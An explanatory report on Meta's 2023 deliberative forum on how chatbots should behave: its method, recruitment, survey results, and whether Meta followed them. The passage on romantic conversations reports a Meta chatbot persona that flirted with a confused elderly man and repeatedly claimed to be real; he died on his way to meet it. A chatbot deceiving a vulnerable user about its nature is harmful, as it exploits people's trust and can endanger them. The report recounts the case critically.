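# Meta's 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI

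## What was the forum, and how was it run?

On 28 and 29 October 2023, about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States met in small online video groups to discuss how AI chatbots should behave. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, paid for the event and called it a Community Forum, its name for the public deliberations it has commissioned since 2022. It worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which the political scientist James Fishkin directs, and the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a policy consultancy. Participants considered what principles should guide how generative AI (software that produces text, images or sound in answer to a prompt) engages with users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024), Stanford's report on the results, came out the following April.

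Accounts differ slightly on who led the forum. Chang and colleagues say the Stanford lab directed the design, while BIT writes that it "designed and delivered" the forum, working with Stanford. Stanford supplied the method and the video platform, and analysed the surveys. BIT wrote educational materials and studied a sample of the discussions, and the polling company YouGov found the participants.

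### The deliberative poll

Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in 1988. It surveys a representative sample of people before and after they study an issue, discuss it in small groups and question experts. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* reports more than 150 of these polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, on subjects from Korean unification to the future of a football stadium in Poznań.

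The method grew out of a criticism of ordinary polls. In *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, Fishkin and Luskin (2005) argue that the typical respondent has hardly thought about a policy question before being asked, and answers off the top of their head. They call such answers "nonattitudes", a term from the political scientist Philip Converse. The Stanford lab attributes the problem to "rational ignorance", meaning that most people sensibly don't spend time learning about a policy when one person's opinion changes almost nothing.

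Fishkin and Luskin argue that, besides lacking information, people mostly talk politics with others like themselves and turn to sources they already agree with. Even someone interested in politics may therefore never hear the other side argued well. A deliberative poll tries to address both problems with balanced briefing papers, randomly assigned discussion groups, and panels of experts who disagree with one another. Participants don't have to reach agreement. If they based their first answers on little information and learn a lot over the weekend, their second answers should be different.

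In the deliberative polls that Fishkin and Luskin review, opinion showed a statistically significant net shift on well over half of the policy questions, and the people who ended up knowing most accounted for a disproportionate share of the change. Voting intentions barely moved in only one case, a poll on Denmark's 2000 referendum on the euro. This fits the theory that deliberation changes opinions less on familiar issues, since the Danes had already been through six referendums on Europe. Chatbots seemed much less familiar in October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, although about 60 percent of the forum's participants had already used one.

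Critics of deliberative polling expect discussion to favour people who are already advantaged and to push groups towards a more extreme version of their initial majority view. Fishkin and Luskin, who both promote the method, reply that only about half of the small groups they studied became more extreme, and that social background hardly predicted who changed their minds. According to the lab, Fishkin has directed or advised every deliberative poll, and he owns the trademark, whose fees support research at his Stanford centre.

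### How Meta came to it

Meta's first experiment of this kind was a set of three online assemblies, not a deliberative poll. According to Platformer's *Facebook's big new experiment in governance*, the company hired BIT to bring together about 250 Facebook users between February and April 2022. They came from five countries and discussed climate posts that mislead without making a claim fact-checkers can refute. Each assembly ended with a vote on a short list of options, from banning such posts to leaving them alone. BIT reported that all three preferred informing users with labels or warnings, a mild option.

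In November 2022 Meta announced a much larger trial. Its vice-president for governance, Brent Harris, in *Improving People’s Experiences Through Community Forums*, presented community forums as a new method for making decisions. Meta had yet to settle whether it would hold any more after the next one, whose participants would make "non-binding recommendations". That forum took place in December, on bullying and harassment in the metaverse, the shared virtual-reality spaces that Meta was then building. It was a deliberative poll, and a very large one: Stanford CDDRL's *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab* gives the attendance as more than 6,300 people in 32 countries. (CDDRL is the Stanford research centre that houses Fishkin's lab.)

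The forum on AI came next. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, announced it in June 2023 in *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI*. He contrasted it with the company's usual user surveys, which collect impressions from people who may not know the subject. He wrote that the principles participants favoured "could then help inform our systems", wording that did not commit Meta to using them.

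Sources agree on the sequence of events but number the 2023 forum differently, because only some count the climate pilot. BIT, which had run the pilot, calls the forum on AI the third. So does Democracy Technologies, an outlet that sent an observer, though it adds that this was the second with Stanford. Chang and colleagues call it the second, and Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum on Generative AI* accordingly calls a successor held in October 2024 the third. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024) describes the climate exercise as a pilot and the metaverse forum as the "first full" one.

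### Topics, briefing and recruitment

Democracy Technologies reported that Meta's generative AI team and governance team chose the topics together with Stanford. One could object that this let the company decide what the public could be asked. Meta also picked the four countries, all of which have many Meta users.

The agenda consisted of 38 ready-made policy proposals, which participants rated, mostly on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). One was that chatbots should be as humanlike as possible, even if the user is not informed. Another was that they should draw mainly on globally recognised authorities such as the World Health Organization. Each proposal came with background material and arguments on both sides. The first day covered how chatbots offer guidance and advice, and the second covered how they interact with people and help people interact with one another.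 Before the weekend, participants received a 50-page information pack, which also covered the basics of how chatbots work. An advisory committee vetted the briefing materials and provided many of the experts for the panels.

YouGov recruited participants from its opt-in panels, pools of people who have signed up to answer surveys. In the original design, Fishkin and Luskin had insisted on random sampling, because only a random draw gives everyone an equal chance of selection. YouGov instead weighted its sample to match each country's population on traits such as age, gender and education. How far this supports claims about whole populations is debatable.

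The first survey also served to recruit participants. YouGov interviewed about 4,000 adults in each country and asked them, among other things, whether they would like to join a series of online discussions. A third said yes, and most of these received an invitation. The remaining 1,502 became the control group, who would answer both surveys but receive no briefing materials and join no discussion. If news about AI shifted opinion that October, it should have shifted the controls' opinions too, which would let the researchers separate its effect from that of the forum. Because the controls had also said they wanted to take part, they were a better comparison than a fresh sample of the public would have been. However, Chang and colleagues do not say in their description of the recruitment whether people were assigned to the two groups at random.

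| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewed | 4,003 | 4,272 | 3,987 | 4,082 | 16,344 |
| Expressed interest | 1,533 | 1,296 | 1,290 | 1,357 | 5,476 |
| Invited to the forum | 1,061 | 1,005 | 940 | 968 | 3,974 |
| Final participants | 336 | 402 | 414 | 393 | 1,545 |
| Assigned to the control group | 472 | 291 | 350 | 389 | 1,502 |
| Final controls | 362 | 236 | 272 | 238 | 1,108 |

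These figures come from Chang and colleagues' summary table. Their text lists slightly fewer final participants for Germany (399) and Spain (413), but with those numbers the country counts do not add up to the published total.

Fewer than one in ten of the people YouGov interviewed took part in the forum. Of those invited, 39 percent took part, ranging from 32 percent in Brazil to 44 percent in Spain. By comparison, 74 percent of the controls completed the second survey. The gap is hardly surprising, since the survey took minutes and the forum took a weekend, but it means that participants went through an extra stage of selection. Turnout still far exceeded the planned 200 people per country. Democracy Technologies' early figure of "over 800" participants is close to the planned total and well below the final one.

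YouGov recruited the four samples independently, and participants deliberated only with people from their own country, in that country's language. Chang and colleagues therefore ask readers to treat the forum as four separate deliberations, and Fishkin refers to "four national experiments" in Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*.

### In the rooms

Each day's session lasted about three hours, beginning with discussion in groups of roughly ten and ending with a plenary in which six experts answered questions. The groups met on a video platform that Stanford had been developing since 2018. Its software did the job that a trained moderator does in a traditional deliberative poll, encouraging quiet participants to speak and restraining talkative ones.

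Much of the moderation on the forum's platform consists of timers and fixed rules, as Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026) explain in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*. Descriptions of the forum often call the platform AI-moderated, which suggests something more sophisticated than what participants encountered. A participant who wants to speak clicks a button. If the floor is free, the microphone opens and a countdown starts, normally from 45 seconds. Otherwise, the participant joins a queue that the whole room can see. A separate button allows a 15-second interruption for urgent matters such as broken sound.

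When nobody has spoken for 20 seconds, a written prompt to speak appears on everyone's screen. A person who has stayed quiet for a set time, typically three minutes, gets a private prompt, which may mention an argument from the briefing materials that the group hasn't discussed. The group can vote to move on to the next proposal, and the software moves it on if it takes too long. The parts of the software that are AI in the narrower sense transcribe speech, estimate whether remarks are abusive and track which arguments have come up. Suspect remarks go to human supervisors, who handle any discipline and can message a participant, stop them from speaking or remove them.

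Towards the end of each discussion, the group drew up questions for the experts. Under the platform's standard procedure, members spend a quarter of an hour proposing a question each, ranking the questions, editing them together and voting for the two they want to send to the plenary. After the weekend, participants and the control group filled in the second survey, which asked about the same proposals as the first.

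Gelauff and colleagues' records also give some idea of how much time participants spent in discussion. They list 166 rooms and 1,602 people. This count is higher than Chang and colleagues' 1,545 because it includes everyone who was ever assigned to a room, not only those who completed both surveys. The schedule gave each person 3.8 hours of small-group time, but people spent a total of 3,243 hours in the rooms, or about two hours each, roughly half of what was planned. The total doesn't show how many people skipped a day and how many left partway through.

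The observer from Democracy Technologies sat in on a few rooms. In one, the group was discussing a proposal that informed users should be free to use chatbots however they like, including for romantic relationships. The first speaker saw no problem and brought up *Her*, the film in which a lonely man falls in love with a voice assistant. The next found the idea creepy, then said it might do less harm than prostitution. Several hands went up, and a real conversation followed.

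Many participants did not realise that they could press a button to end their turn before their 45 seconds ran out, so when a speaker finished early, everyone sat in silence until the timer expired. A human moderator would have called on the next person. Despite repeated prompts, some people kept their cameras off and contributed nothing while the observer was watching.

It is harder to tell whether such lapses affect the results. Gelauff and colleagues cite a Finnish trial that randomly assigned people to meet in person with a moderator, by ordinary video call with a moderator, or on the Stanford platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three. This is decent evidence that the software does not distort the average result, but it does little to settle concerns about the people who never spoke. In every country, the forum's own participants rated the value of the small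 groups above 8 out of 10, so they seem not to have minded the lapses much.

The observer, too, found most participants enthusiastic, but some were confused about why Meta was consulting them in particular and what would happen to their answers. Meta had not committed beforehand to any specific follow-up.

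## What did participants conclude, and did deliberation change their minds?

By the end of the weekend, participants in all four countries were willing to let chatbots remember past conversations and imitate people, provided that users knew about it. On most questions, they had already leaned that way before the forum. The weekend changed some opinions, a few of them by a lot. But Chang and colleagues compared participants with the control group on 36 proposals in each country, and in about four out of five comparisons they found no effect distinguishable from chance.

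### What participants favoured

These are the percentages of participants who favoured some of the main proposals in the second survey, from Chang and colleagues' tables.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations, even if the user is not informed | 30 | 25 | 38 | 34 |
| Use past conversations if the user is informed | 78 | 74 | 84 | 75 |
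| The same, if the user can also see and delete them | 83 | 81 | 88 | 78 |
| Use online activity to personalise answers | 65 | 32 | 59 | 43 |
| The same, with the user's permission | 83 | 58 | 80 | 71 |
| Be as humanlike as possible, even if the user is not informed | 24 | 15 | 19 | 19 |
| Be as humanlike as possible if the user is informed | 63 | 58 | 62 | 52 |
| Limit conversations to friendly companionship, not romance | 78 | 78 | 77 | 73 |
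| Allow informed users any use, including romance | 38 | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| Be predictable and inoffensive by default | 73 | 66 | 66 | 67 |
| Be free to give offensive answers if users are informed | 50 | 42 | 51 | 51 |

Participants chose one of four options for how often a chatbot should tell people that they are talking to a bot. A notice at sign-up was the most popular choice in every country, though never with a majority. It was chosen by 49 percent in Germany, 45 in Spain, 43 in Brazil and 39 in the United States. Periodic reminders were only two points behind in Spain and the United States. Only 3 to 5 percent thought a notice unnecessary, so participants disagreed almost entirely about frequency. The share of American participants who wanted a reminder with every answer fell from a third before the forum to 19 percent afterwards.

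Support for using past conversations was also 40 to 50 points higher when users would be told about it, and a few points higher still when they could delete those conversations. The survey defined "informing" users loosely, as "somehow reminding or notifying" them that the chatbot had been designed in a particular way (questions reprinted in *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026). Chang and colleagues read the answers as a sign that participants valued "user consent", but most of the questions were about informing users, and a person can know about something without having any say in it. The proposals on deleting past conversations and on permission to use online activity are better evidence that people wanted control.

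One question asked participants how humanlike chatbots should be, from "never" humanlike to "as human-like as possible", and did not mention informing users. Spain was the only country where a majority ended up on the humanlike side, with 54 percent after the forum compared with 38 percent before it.

Answers about how freely people should be able to use chatbots depended heavily on wording. In Brazil, 64 percent agreed that users, informed or not, should be free to interact with chatbots in any way they desire within legal bounds. Only 38 percent agreed that informed users should be free to use them in any way they like, "including romantic relationships". Taken literally, the first proposal already permits nearly everything in the second, so the mention of romance probably put many people off. BIT, which read a sample of the discussions, singled out participants in Spain and Brazil as strongly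 against romance with chatbots, but support in the survey was 37 or 38 percent in every country.

Informing users did much less to make offensive answers acceptable. Even for a chatbot with a joke-telling personality, only the American participants had a majority in favour (53 percent). Participants preferred an inoffensive default with a user control for how predictable the chatbot is, which 69 to 75 percent supported. Support for allowing offensive answers was about 20 points higher among German men than German women, a wider gap than any between countries on the subject.

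The countries differed most clearly over personal data. Twice as many Brazilians as Germans would let a chatbot use a user's online activity when the proposal didn't mention permission. Brazilians were also much more likely to want chatbots to present perspectives from the country that made them (77 percent, against 48 to 58 percent elsewhere). In all four countries, support for using national organisations' perspectives again depended on a condition. Between 61 and 70 percent agreed if those perspectives respected human rights and did not marginalise anyone, but only 30 to 44 percent agreed regardless.

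### How much of the change came from the forum?

Opinions can drift without any deliberation, if only because people think again after answering a first survey. Chang and colleagues therefore calculate a difference-in-differences, which is the change among participants minus the change in the control group over the same period:

net effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

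The calculation assumes that, without the forum, participants' opinions would have changed as the control group's did. The proposal that chatbots should use past conversations even if the user is not informed shows why subtracting the control group's change matters. The figures are average ratings from 0 to 10, and the last column is calculated from unrounded changes.

| | Participants before → after | Controls before → after | Net effect | Statistically significant? |
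|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.08 → 4.02 | 5.75 → 5.85 | −1.15 | Yes |
| Germany | 4.14 → 3.23 | 4.43 → 3.98 | −0.46 | No |
| Spain | 5.04 → 4.34 | 5.07 → 4.85 | −0.49 | Yes |
| United States | 5.11 → 4.15 | 5.14 → 4.77 | −0.60 | Yes |

Participants' views shifted nearly as much in Germany as in Brazil, but German controls, who had read and discussed nothing, moved half as far as German participants in the same direction. The remaining difference is not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than one time in 20. Brazilian controls hardly moved, and the net effect in Brazil was more than one point, the largest in the study. Support among Brazilians aged 18 to 24 fell by about 30 percentage points, although that group had only about 50 members.

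Across the 36 proposals, the forum had statistically significant net effects on 7 in Brazil, 8 in Germany, 11 in Spain and 4 in the United States, for a total of 30 out of 144 tests. If the forum had changed nothing, about 7 would have been significant by chance, so it almost certainly changed something. Ten of the 30 also pass a stricter test that only one or two of the 144 should pass by chance. The American results alone are much weaker evidence, because if the tests were independent, chance would produce four or more significant results out of 36 about one time in ten.

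Two of the 30 concern how often chatbots should disclose that they are bots, and these are hard to interpret. Chang and colleagues describe the averages as ratings from 0 to 10, but the question offered four options and "don't know". The published averages match a coding that numbers the options from 1 to 4 and counts "don't know" as 5, one step beyond never informing anyone.

Some of the change came from people making up their minds for the first time. German support for letting informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots rose from 26 to 37 percent, while opposition stayed at 50 percent. Most of the increase came from a nine-point drop in "don't know" answers, as one would expect on a question that many people had not thought about before. Spain's shift on humanlike chatbots looks more like persuasion, because opposition there fell by eight points. The table of net effects omits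 that question, but it includes the similar proposal about informed users, on which Spain's effect was significant.

Chang and colleagues add that opinions that didn't change are also valuable, because participants kept them after hearing the opposing arguments. That is reasonable, but it makes it hard for the forum to fail, because the outcome counts as a result of deliberation whether or not opinions change.

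### Movement beneath the averages

A proposal's average rating can stay the same while individuals change their ratings in opposite directions. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), two of whom had helped build the Stanford platform, looked for such changes in Meta's 2022 and 2023 forums. For every pair of respondents, they checked whether whoever rated a proposal higher before the forum still did afterwards. They measured this with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if every pair keeps its order and 0 if as many pairs swap as keep it.

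In 2023, participants' rank order changed more than controls' on 41 of 44 questions. The median correlation between first and second answers was 0.33 for participants and 0.39 for controls. The difference was consistent across questions but small. On a typical question, about 66 of every 100 pairs of participants kept their order, compared with 69 among controls. Rank order evidently changes a great deal even when people simply answer the same survey twice.

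The spread of participants' ratings also shrank on 40 of the 44 questions, by a median of 9 percent, so there is little sign of the polarisation that critics of group discussion expect. The controls' ratings converged too, by 6 percent. Goyal and colleagues interpret the extra reshuffling as a sign that participants genuinely reconsidered their views. But it may partly follow from the convergence, since small random changes in people's answers will reverse the order of more pairs when the ratings lie closer together. The study also leaves out anyone who had no opinion in either survey, and so misses the people who formed one over the weekend.

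### Whose opinions are these?

Chang and colleagues state that participants were "highly representative" and that the results are therefore "generalizable to the general population of each country". The evidence for this is weaker than the wording suggests, because the participants came from opt-in panels and were a small minority of the people YouGov interviewed. Weighting can correct for having too many graduates or too few young women, but not for having too many people who are willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots, unless that willingness is correlated with age, gender or education.

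Stanford also argues that participants and controls started with similar attitudes. This was true in three of the countries, where the two groups differed significantly on only three proposals in Brazil, two in Spain and one in the United States, about as many as chance would produce. But the controls had volunteered too, so their similarity to participants is weak evidence that participants resembled the public. A better check would compare participants with the more than 10,000 YouGov interviewees who had not expressed interest in the discussions. Chang and colleagues don't publish that comparison.

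The German sample fails even the easier test, because participants and controls differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals before deliberation. Chang and colleagues reply that the gaps were small and that both groups were generally on the same side of the scale. But the largest gap was 1.1 points, which is bigger than nearly every effect the forum had.

These gaps also cast doubt on some of the German effects. When a group's ratings are unusually low in one survey, partly by chance, they tend to rise in the next regardless of what happens in between. Five of Germany's eight significant effects concern proposals on which the two groups had started apart, and all five are in the direction that would close the gap. The largest is on whether chatbots should rely mainly on sources from the user's own country. Participants' average rating rose from 5.32 to 5.80 while the controls' fell from 6.02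 to 5.49, so more than half of the one-point effect comes from the controls, who never attended. This objection doesn't apply to the Brazilian result on past conversations, where participants started below the controls and then moved further away from them.

Such gaps could arise even though, according to Goyal and colleagues, people were randomly assigned to the forum or the control group. Random assignment only guarantees similar groups if nearly everyone stays in them, and most of the people invited to the forum never took part. Researchers often deal with this by comparing everyone they invited, including those who didn't come, with all the controls, but that was impossible here because invitees who didn't attend never received the second survey.

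### Discussion, reading or experts?

Ciesla writes in *Understanding Participation in Deliberative Polling* that the control group was meant to demonstrate that any changes were "a direct result of the deliberative event". At best, it can show this for the event as a whole. The control group took part in none of the event, so nobody can tell from this design whether the discussions mattered or whether reading the briefing and hearing the experts would have been enough. A third group that received only the briefing materials would have helped.

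An experiment by Hewitt and colleagues gives indirect evidence that some of the forum's effect may have come from exposure to the arguments, which doesn't require a weekend of discussion with other people. They had 4,088 Americans chat for about ten minutes with one of six AI models, three-quarters of them about a policy topic and the rest about travel. The policy topics included 34 of the forum's proposals. The policy chats tended to move opinions in the same direction as the forum had moved its American participants, while the travel chats showed no such relationship. Hewitt and colleagues caution that similar shifts can have different causes. They also found that ratings spread further apart after the chats, whereas in the deliberative polls they had drawn closer together.

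A 2021 deliberation at American colleges, held on the same platform, also provides some evidence that the groups influenced people. Goyal and colleagues found that participants moved further towards a proposal when people in their room spoke more favourably of it. The effect was only a little weaker among those who had said nothing on that topic, so the silent participants whom the observer noticed at Meta's forum may have been listening. But the college event had no control group, and people may have spoken favourably because the briefing had already persuaded them.

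Participants learned something, but less than the phrase "informed opinion" might suggest. Chang and colleagues asked five factual questions before and after deliberation. Scores rose on all five in Germany, Spain and the United States, and on four in Brazil. They rose most on the question of what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate (state false things as fact), but only in Germany could more than half of participants answer it correctly afterwards, and only 21 percent of Spanish participants knew what kind of data language models train on. Chang and colleagues do not publish control-group figures for these questions.

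### Meta's summary of the results

Broxmeyer's announcement for Meta reported that participants' perspectives changed "by as much as 20.5% on some questions", but the largest shifts in any country's support for or opposition to a proposal were about 16 points. The 20.5 figure matches the rise in the share of German participants who correctly explained hallucinations, from 39.5 to 60.0 percent. If that is its source, Meta presented a gain in knowledge as a change of opinion.

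Broxmeyer also wrote that agreement with using past conversations, as long as people are informed, "rose as a result of the deliberations". The share in favour rose by 11 points in Spain and 7 in the United States, but fell slightly in Brazil and Germany. Subtracting the control group's change in average rating leaves an effect of zero in the United States and 0.90 in Spain. The Spanish effect is large and significant, but nearly half of it comes from a fall in the Spanish control group's rating.

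The announcement is right that majorities in all four countries accepted humanlike chatbots if users are informed, and that majorities ended up seeing AI's impact as positive. The share who saw it as positive rose by 4 to 9 points, and in the United States it had been just under half before the forum. Chang and colleagues give no control comparison for these increases, so it is unknown whether the forum caused them.

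Participants grew more opposed to a proposal to use past conversations without the user's knowledge, but Meta left this out of its list of key findings. The forum had a significant effect in the same direction in three countries on only two proposals, this one and the one that lets users see and delete those conversations.

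## What did Meta do with the results?

Meta says the forum shaped some of its most basic choices about generative AI, but its published account contains no product name or date that outsiders could check. Democracy Technologies noted that public bodies usually make a formal agreement with participants about follow-up. Meta regarded its forums as experimental and made no such agreement. Kris Rose, Meta's head of governance insights, told the outlet that "the commitment is very real" and accepted that people would want proof.

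### What Meta says the forum influenced

Meta describes how it claims to have used the results on a web page, *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, which it updated in March 2026. The claim that is easiest to connect with a finding is that the forum helped a team of design and product experts choose "a more neutral user experience" as the default setting for AI agents, which are software that carries out tasks for a user. Between 66 and 73 percent of participants had wanted chatbots to be predictable and inoffensive by default, which is similar to that setting. But they were rating chatbots, and an outsider can't tell which agents received the setting or what the team would have chosen without the forum.

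Meta reports an "overwhelming consensus" that chatbots should use past conversations as long as users know about it. The forum's results support this, although most participants already leaned that way beforehand. Meta says the findings informed its strategy on memory but doesn't describe that strategy.

Meta also writes that participants' wish for transparency and control guided features "such as user notifications". The claim is plausible but nearly impossible to test, because a company might add such features for other reasons. New York and Maine, for example, have passed laws that require chatbots to disclose that they are not people.

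The claim about vulnerable users is the hardest to trace. Meta writes that participants stressed the importance of considering these users and that this "has informed our product strategy", but cites no proposal or percentage. The claim may rest on remarks from the small-group discussions, since Meta receives their main themes along with the survey results.

Meta has been more specific about the effect of its 2022 forum on the metaverse. On its overview page, Meta says that forum played a "direct role" in adding mute assist, a tool based on automatic speech detection, to its virtual-reality platform Horizon. Outsiders have only Meta's statement as evidence of the connection.

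Some of the vagueness comes from the forum's design. Meta wanted the 2023 forum to address basic values so that it could return to the answers as the technology changed. Its criteria for choosing a topic also require that the possible solutions affect a whole area of governance, not just one product. Choosing broad questions is a sensible way to keep the results from going out of date, but it also means Meta could present many later decisions as consistent with the forum.

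### Romantic conversations

One can also look for the forum's influence by comparing its findings with what Meta later allowed its chatbots to do. About three-quarters of participants in each country wanted chatbots to offer friendly companionship but not romance. In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* that Meta's internal rules treated romance as a feature of its chatbots and even allowed them to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual".

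The rules ran to more than 200 pages, and staff and contractors used them when building and training Meta's AI products. Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved them, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages on romance with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman Andy Stone called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and admitted that enforcement had been uneven. However, Horwitz reported that Meta had not changed the provisions that let chatbots role-play romantically with adults.

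The passages on children caused the scandal, but the rules for adults are easier to compare with the forum, because its proposals on romance concerned users in general and participants weren't asked separately about children. Meta allowed adults romantic uses of its chatbots that most participants wanted to exclude. In its defence, it could have pointed to other answers, such as the Brazilian majority for letting people use chatbots in any legal way they desire.

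Horwitz also wrote about Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey who had suffered a stroke and had recently become confused. In March 2025 he set out to meet "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona Meta had created. It had flirted with him, given him an address in New York and repeatedly told him it was real. He fell on the way to the train and died three days later.

A line at the top of the chat said that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The persona's name also had "AI" in small type below it and a blue check mark beside it. So Meta had technically told him that he was talking to an AI. A notice at sign-up, the forum's most popular option for disclosure, would hardly have done more. A reminder with every answer would have kept the fact in view, but American participants liked that option less after the forum than before.

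The disclosure question covered how often a chatbot should identify itself, not whether it may later claim to be human. Horwitz found no restriction on such claims in Meta's rules. The forum's most relevant finding is that no more than 24 percent of participants in any country supported making chatbots as humanlike as possible even if the user is not informed.

Court documents give some idea of what Meta's leaders discussed in the months after the forum. New Mexico's attorney general, who is suing the company over harm to children, released them in January 2026. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) quotes the summary of a meeting on 20 February 2024. According to the summary, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted rules "less restrictive than proposed", based on "general principles of choice and non-censorship", that would let adults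 have "racier" conversations about sex. Nick Clegg, who had announced the forum eight months earlier, wrote in an email that he thought the company's approach to sexualised companions was unwise.

Stone accused the state of "cherry-picking" and said the documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users. None of the cited documents was written by Zuckerberg. The article does not mention the forum, so it is unknown whether anyone in these discussions considered what its participants had said about romance.

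Meta's later restrictions mostly concerned teenagers. *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, October 2025) announced that parents would be able to switch off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters, or block particular characters. Meta had not yet launched those controls when it said in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters worldwide (Babu, 2026, *Meta halts teens’ access to AI characters globally*). A spokesperson said a new version was in development for both adults and teenagers (Ammon News, *Meta is stopping teens from chatting with its AI characters*). In October 2026 Meta added supervision to its separate Meta AI app. Parents can see which topics their children have asked about but not the conversations (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*).

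None of these measures would have protected Wongbandue. In Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta’s AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), Robert Mahari of Stanford's CodeX centre argued that anyone who is lonely may be vulnerable to AI companions, and worried that policymakers would rely too heavily on age limits. If the forum did make Meta pay more attention to vulnerable users, the effect on adults is hard to see in these measures.

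### Personal data

Meta (2025) announced in October that it would start using people's conversations with its AI features to choose the posts and advertisements they see. A chat about hiking, for instance, might lead to advertisements for boots. The company began notifying users on 7 October, and the change took effect on 16 December in "most regions", which it did not list. It promised not to use conversations about subjects such as health, religion, politics and sexual orientation to choose advertisements. Users could adjust their advertising preferences but could not opt out of the change (Nusca, 2025, *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads*).

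Large majorities at the forum accepted a proposal for chatbots to draw on earlier conversations in order to serve the user better, provided that the user knew about it. The proposal did not mention advertising, or using a conversation to select what someone sees elsewhere on Facebook or Instagram. The forum therefore gave Meta no mandate for the change, but the change doesn't contradict what participants said.

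*Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) reports that Instagram's revised privacy policy lets Meta use information from across its products to personalise its AI features. The forum had asked about this kind of personalisation. In Germany and the United States, only a minority of participants thought that chatbots should use a user's online activity to personalise their answers, but a majority accepted it if the user gave permission.

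Whether the policy meets that condition depends on what counts as permission, which the forum didn't define. Someone who keeps using Instagram after receiving a notice has arguably agreed to the new terms, but many people would expect to be able to refuse them without leaving the service. On advertising, Meta notified its users but gave them no way to refuse.

### Criticism of the arrangement

Aviv Ovadya, who advocates deliberative approaches to governing AI, saw Meta's metaverse forum from the inside. In WIRED's *Meta Ran a Giant Experiment in Governance* (2023), published before the forum on AI, he argued that such a process could be truly democratic only if it gave participants "greater power and agency" and was more public and transparent. The AI forum did little to address his objection about power, since Meta could adopt, adapt or drop any recommendation and participants could not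 make the company explain its choice.

Canning Malkin, a founding member of the Global Citizens' Assembly Network, sees an earlier problem in agenda setting. She told Democracy Technologies that public bodies rarely approach deliberation neutrally and set a "ceiling" on it before anyone selects the participants or experts. In her view, any discussion of the agenda has to address who ultimately holds power and how they want others to perceive it.

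These objections are stronger together, because more power over the answers would matter little if Meta could keep the most consequential questions off the agenda. Advertising, for example, is central to Meta's business, so a proposal to use chatbot conversations for advertising would have tested the public's views on a real conflict between users' interests and the company's. No source shows that anyone at Meta kept such a proposal out, and the company may not have been planning to use conversations this way in 2023. But participants could not add the proposal themselves, because they discussed and rated ready-made ones.

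There is still a good case for holding the forum. Stanford published the results country by country, including findings that fit poorly with Meta's later conduct, such as participants' opposition to romance with chatbots. A company that wanted only good publicity could have run a private survey and released just the favourable results. Ovadya himself called the metaverse forum a "valuable proof of concept for transnational democratic governance", and 82 percent of its participants said they would recommend the format to Meta for future decisions.

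Meta's terms were not unusually weak compared with those that governments set. Many governments promise only to "consider" what a citizens' assembly recommends, and several such exercises have led to little or nothing. But, as Democracy Technologies points out, the public can put political pressure on a government that ignores its citizens' recommendations, while a private company does not answer to the public in the same way.

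Meta has made a firmer commitment to its Oversight Board, which it set up in 2020 to rule on disputes about posts and accounts. It pledged to carry out the board's decisions unless doing so would break the law, but the board's recommendations are not binding. Meta drew criticism when it did not follow a recommendation to suspend the account of Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, who had posted videos threatening his opponents with violence. Democracy Technologies suggests that Meta could commit in advance to a specific response to future forums. A promise to answer each main finding in writing, for example, would leave the decisions with the company but show which findings it had rejected and why.

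### The 2024 forum

Meta and Stanford held another forum on generative AI in October 2024, with 887 participants in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa and a control group of 1,033. Participants discussed how AI agents should interact with users and how far the agents should act on their own initiative. In their April 2025 report on the forum, Chang and colleagues again treat the national samples as independent deliberations.

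Participants supported agents that remember earlier conversations, especially if users can see and control what happens, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. They preferred agents adapted to their culture or region over standardised ones, and favoured humanlike agents that respond to emotional cues. In 2023, majorities had accepted humanlike chatbots, provided users know about the design. The two results don't show that opinion became more favourable, because the countries and questions differed.

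The lab also partly answered the critics in its announcement. It said that Meta would disclose more about how it used the results and support independent researchers who wanted to study the data, and that the lab would hold calls with participants from every forum since 2022 to explain what had come of their input. Meta's updated page on the 2023 forum provides some of the promised disclosure but names no products, so participants know little more than other outsiders about how Meta used the results. A further forum, involving several companies, followed in November 2025.

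### DeliberationBench

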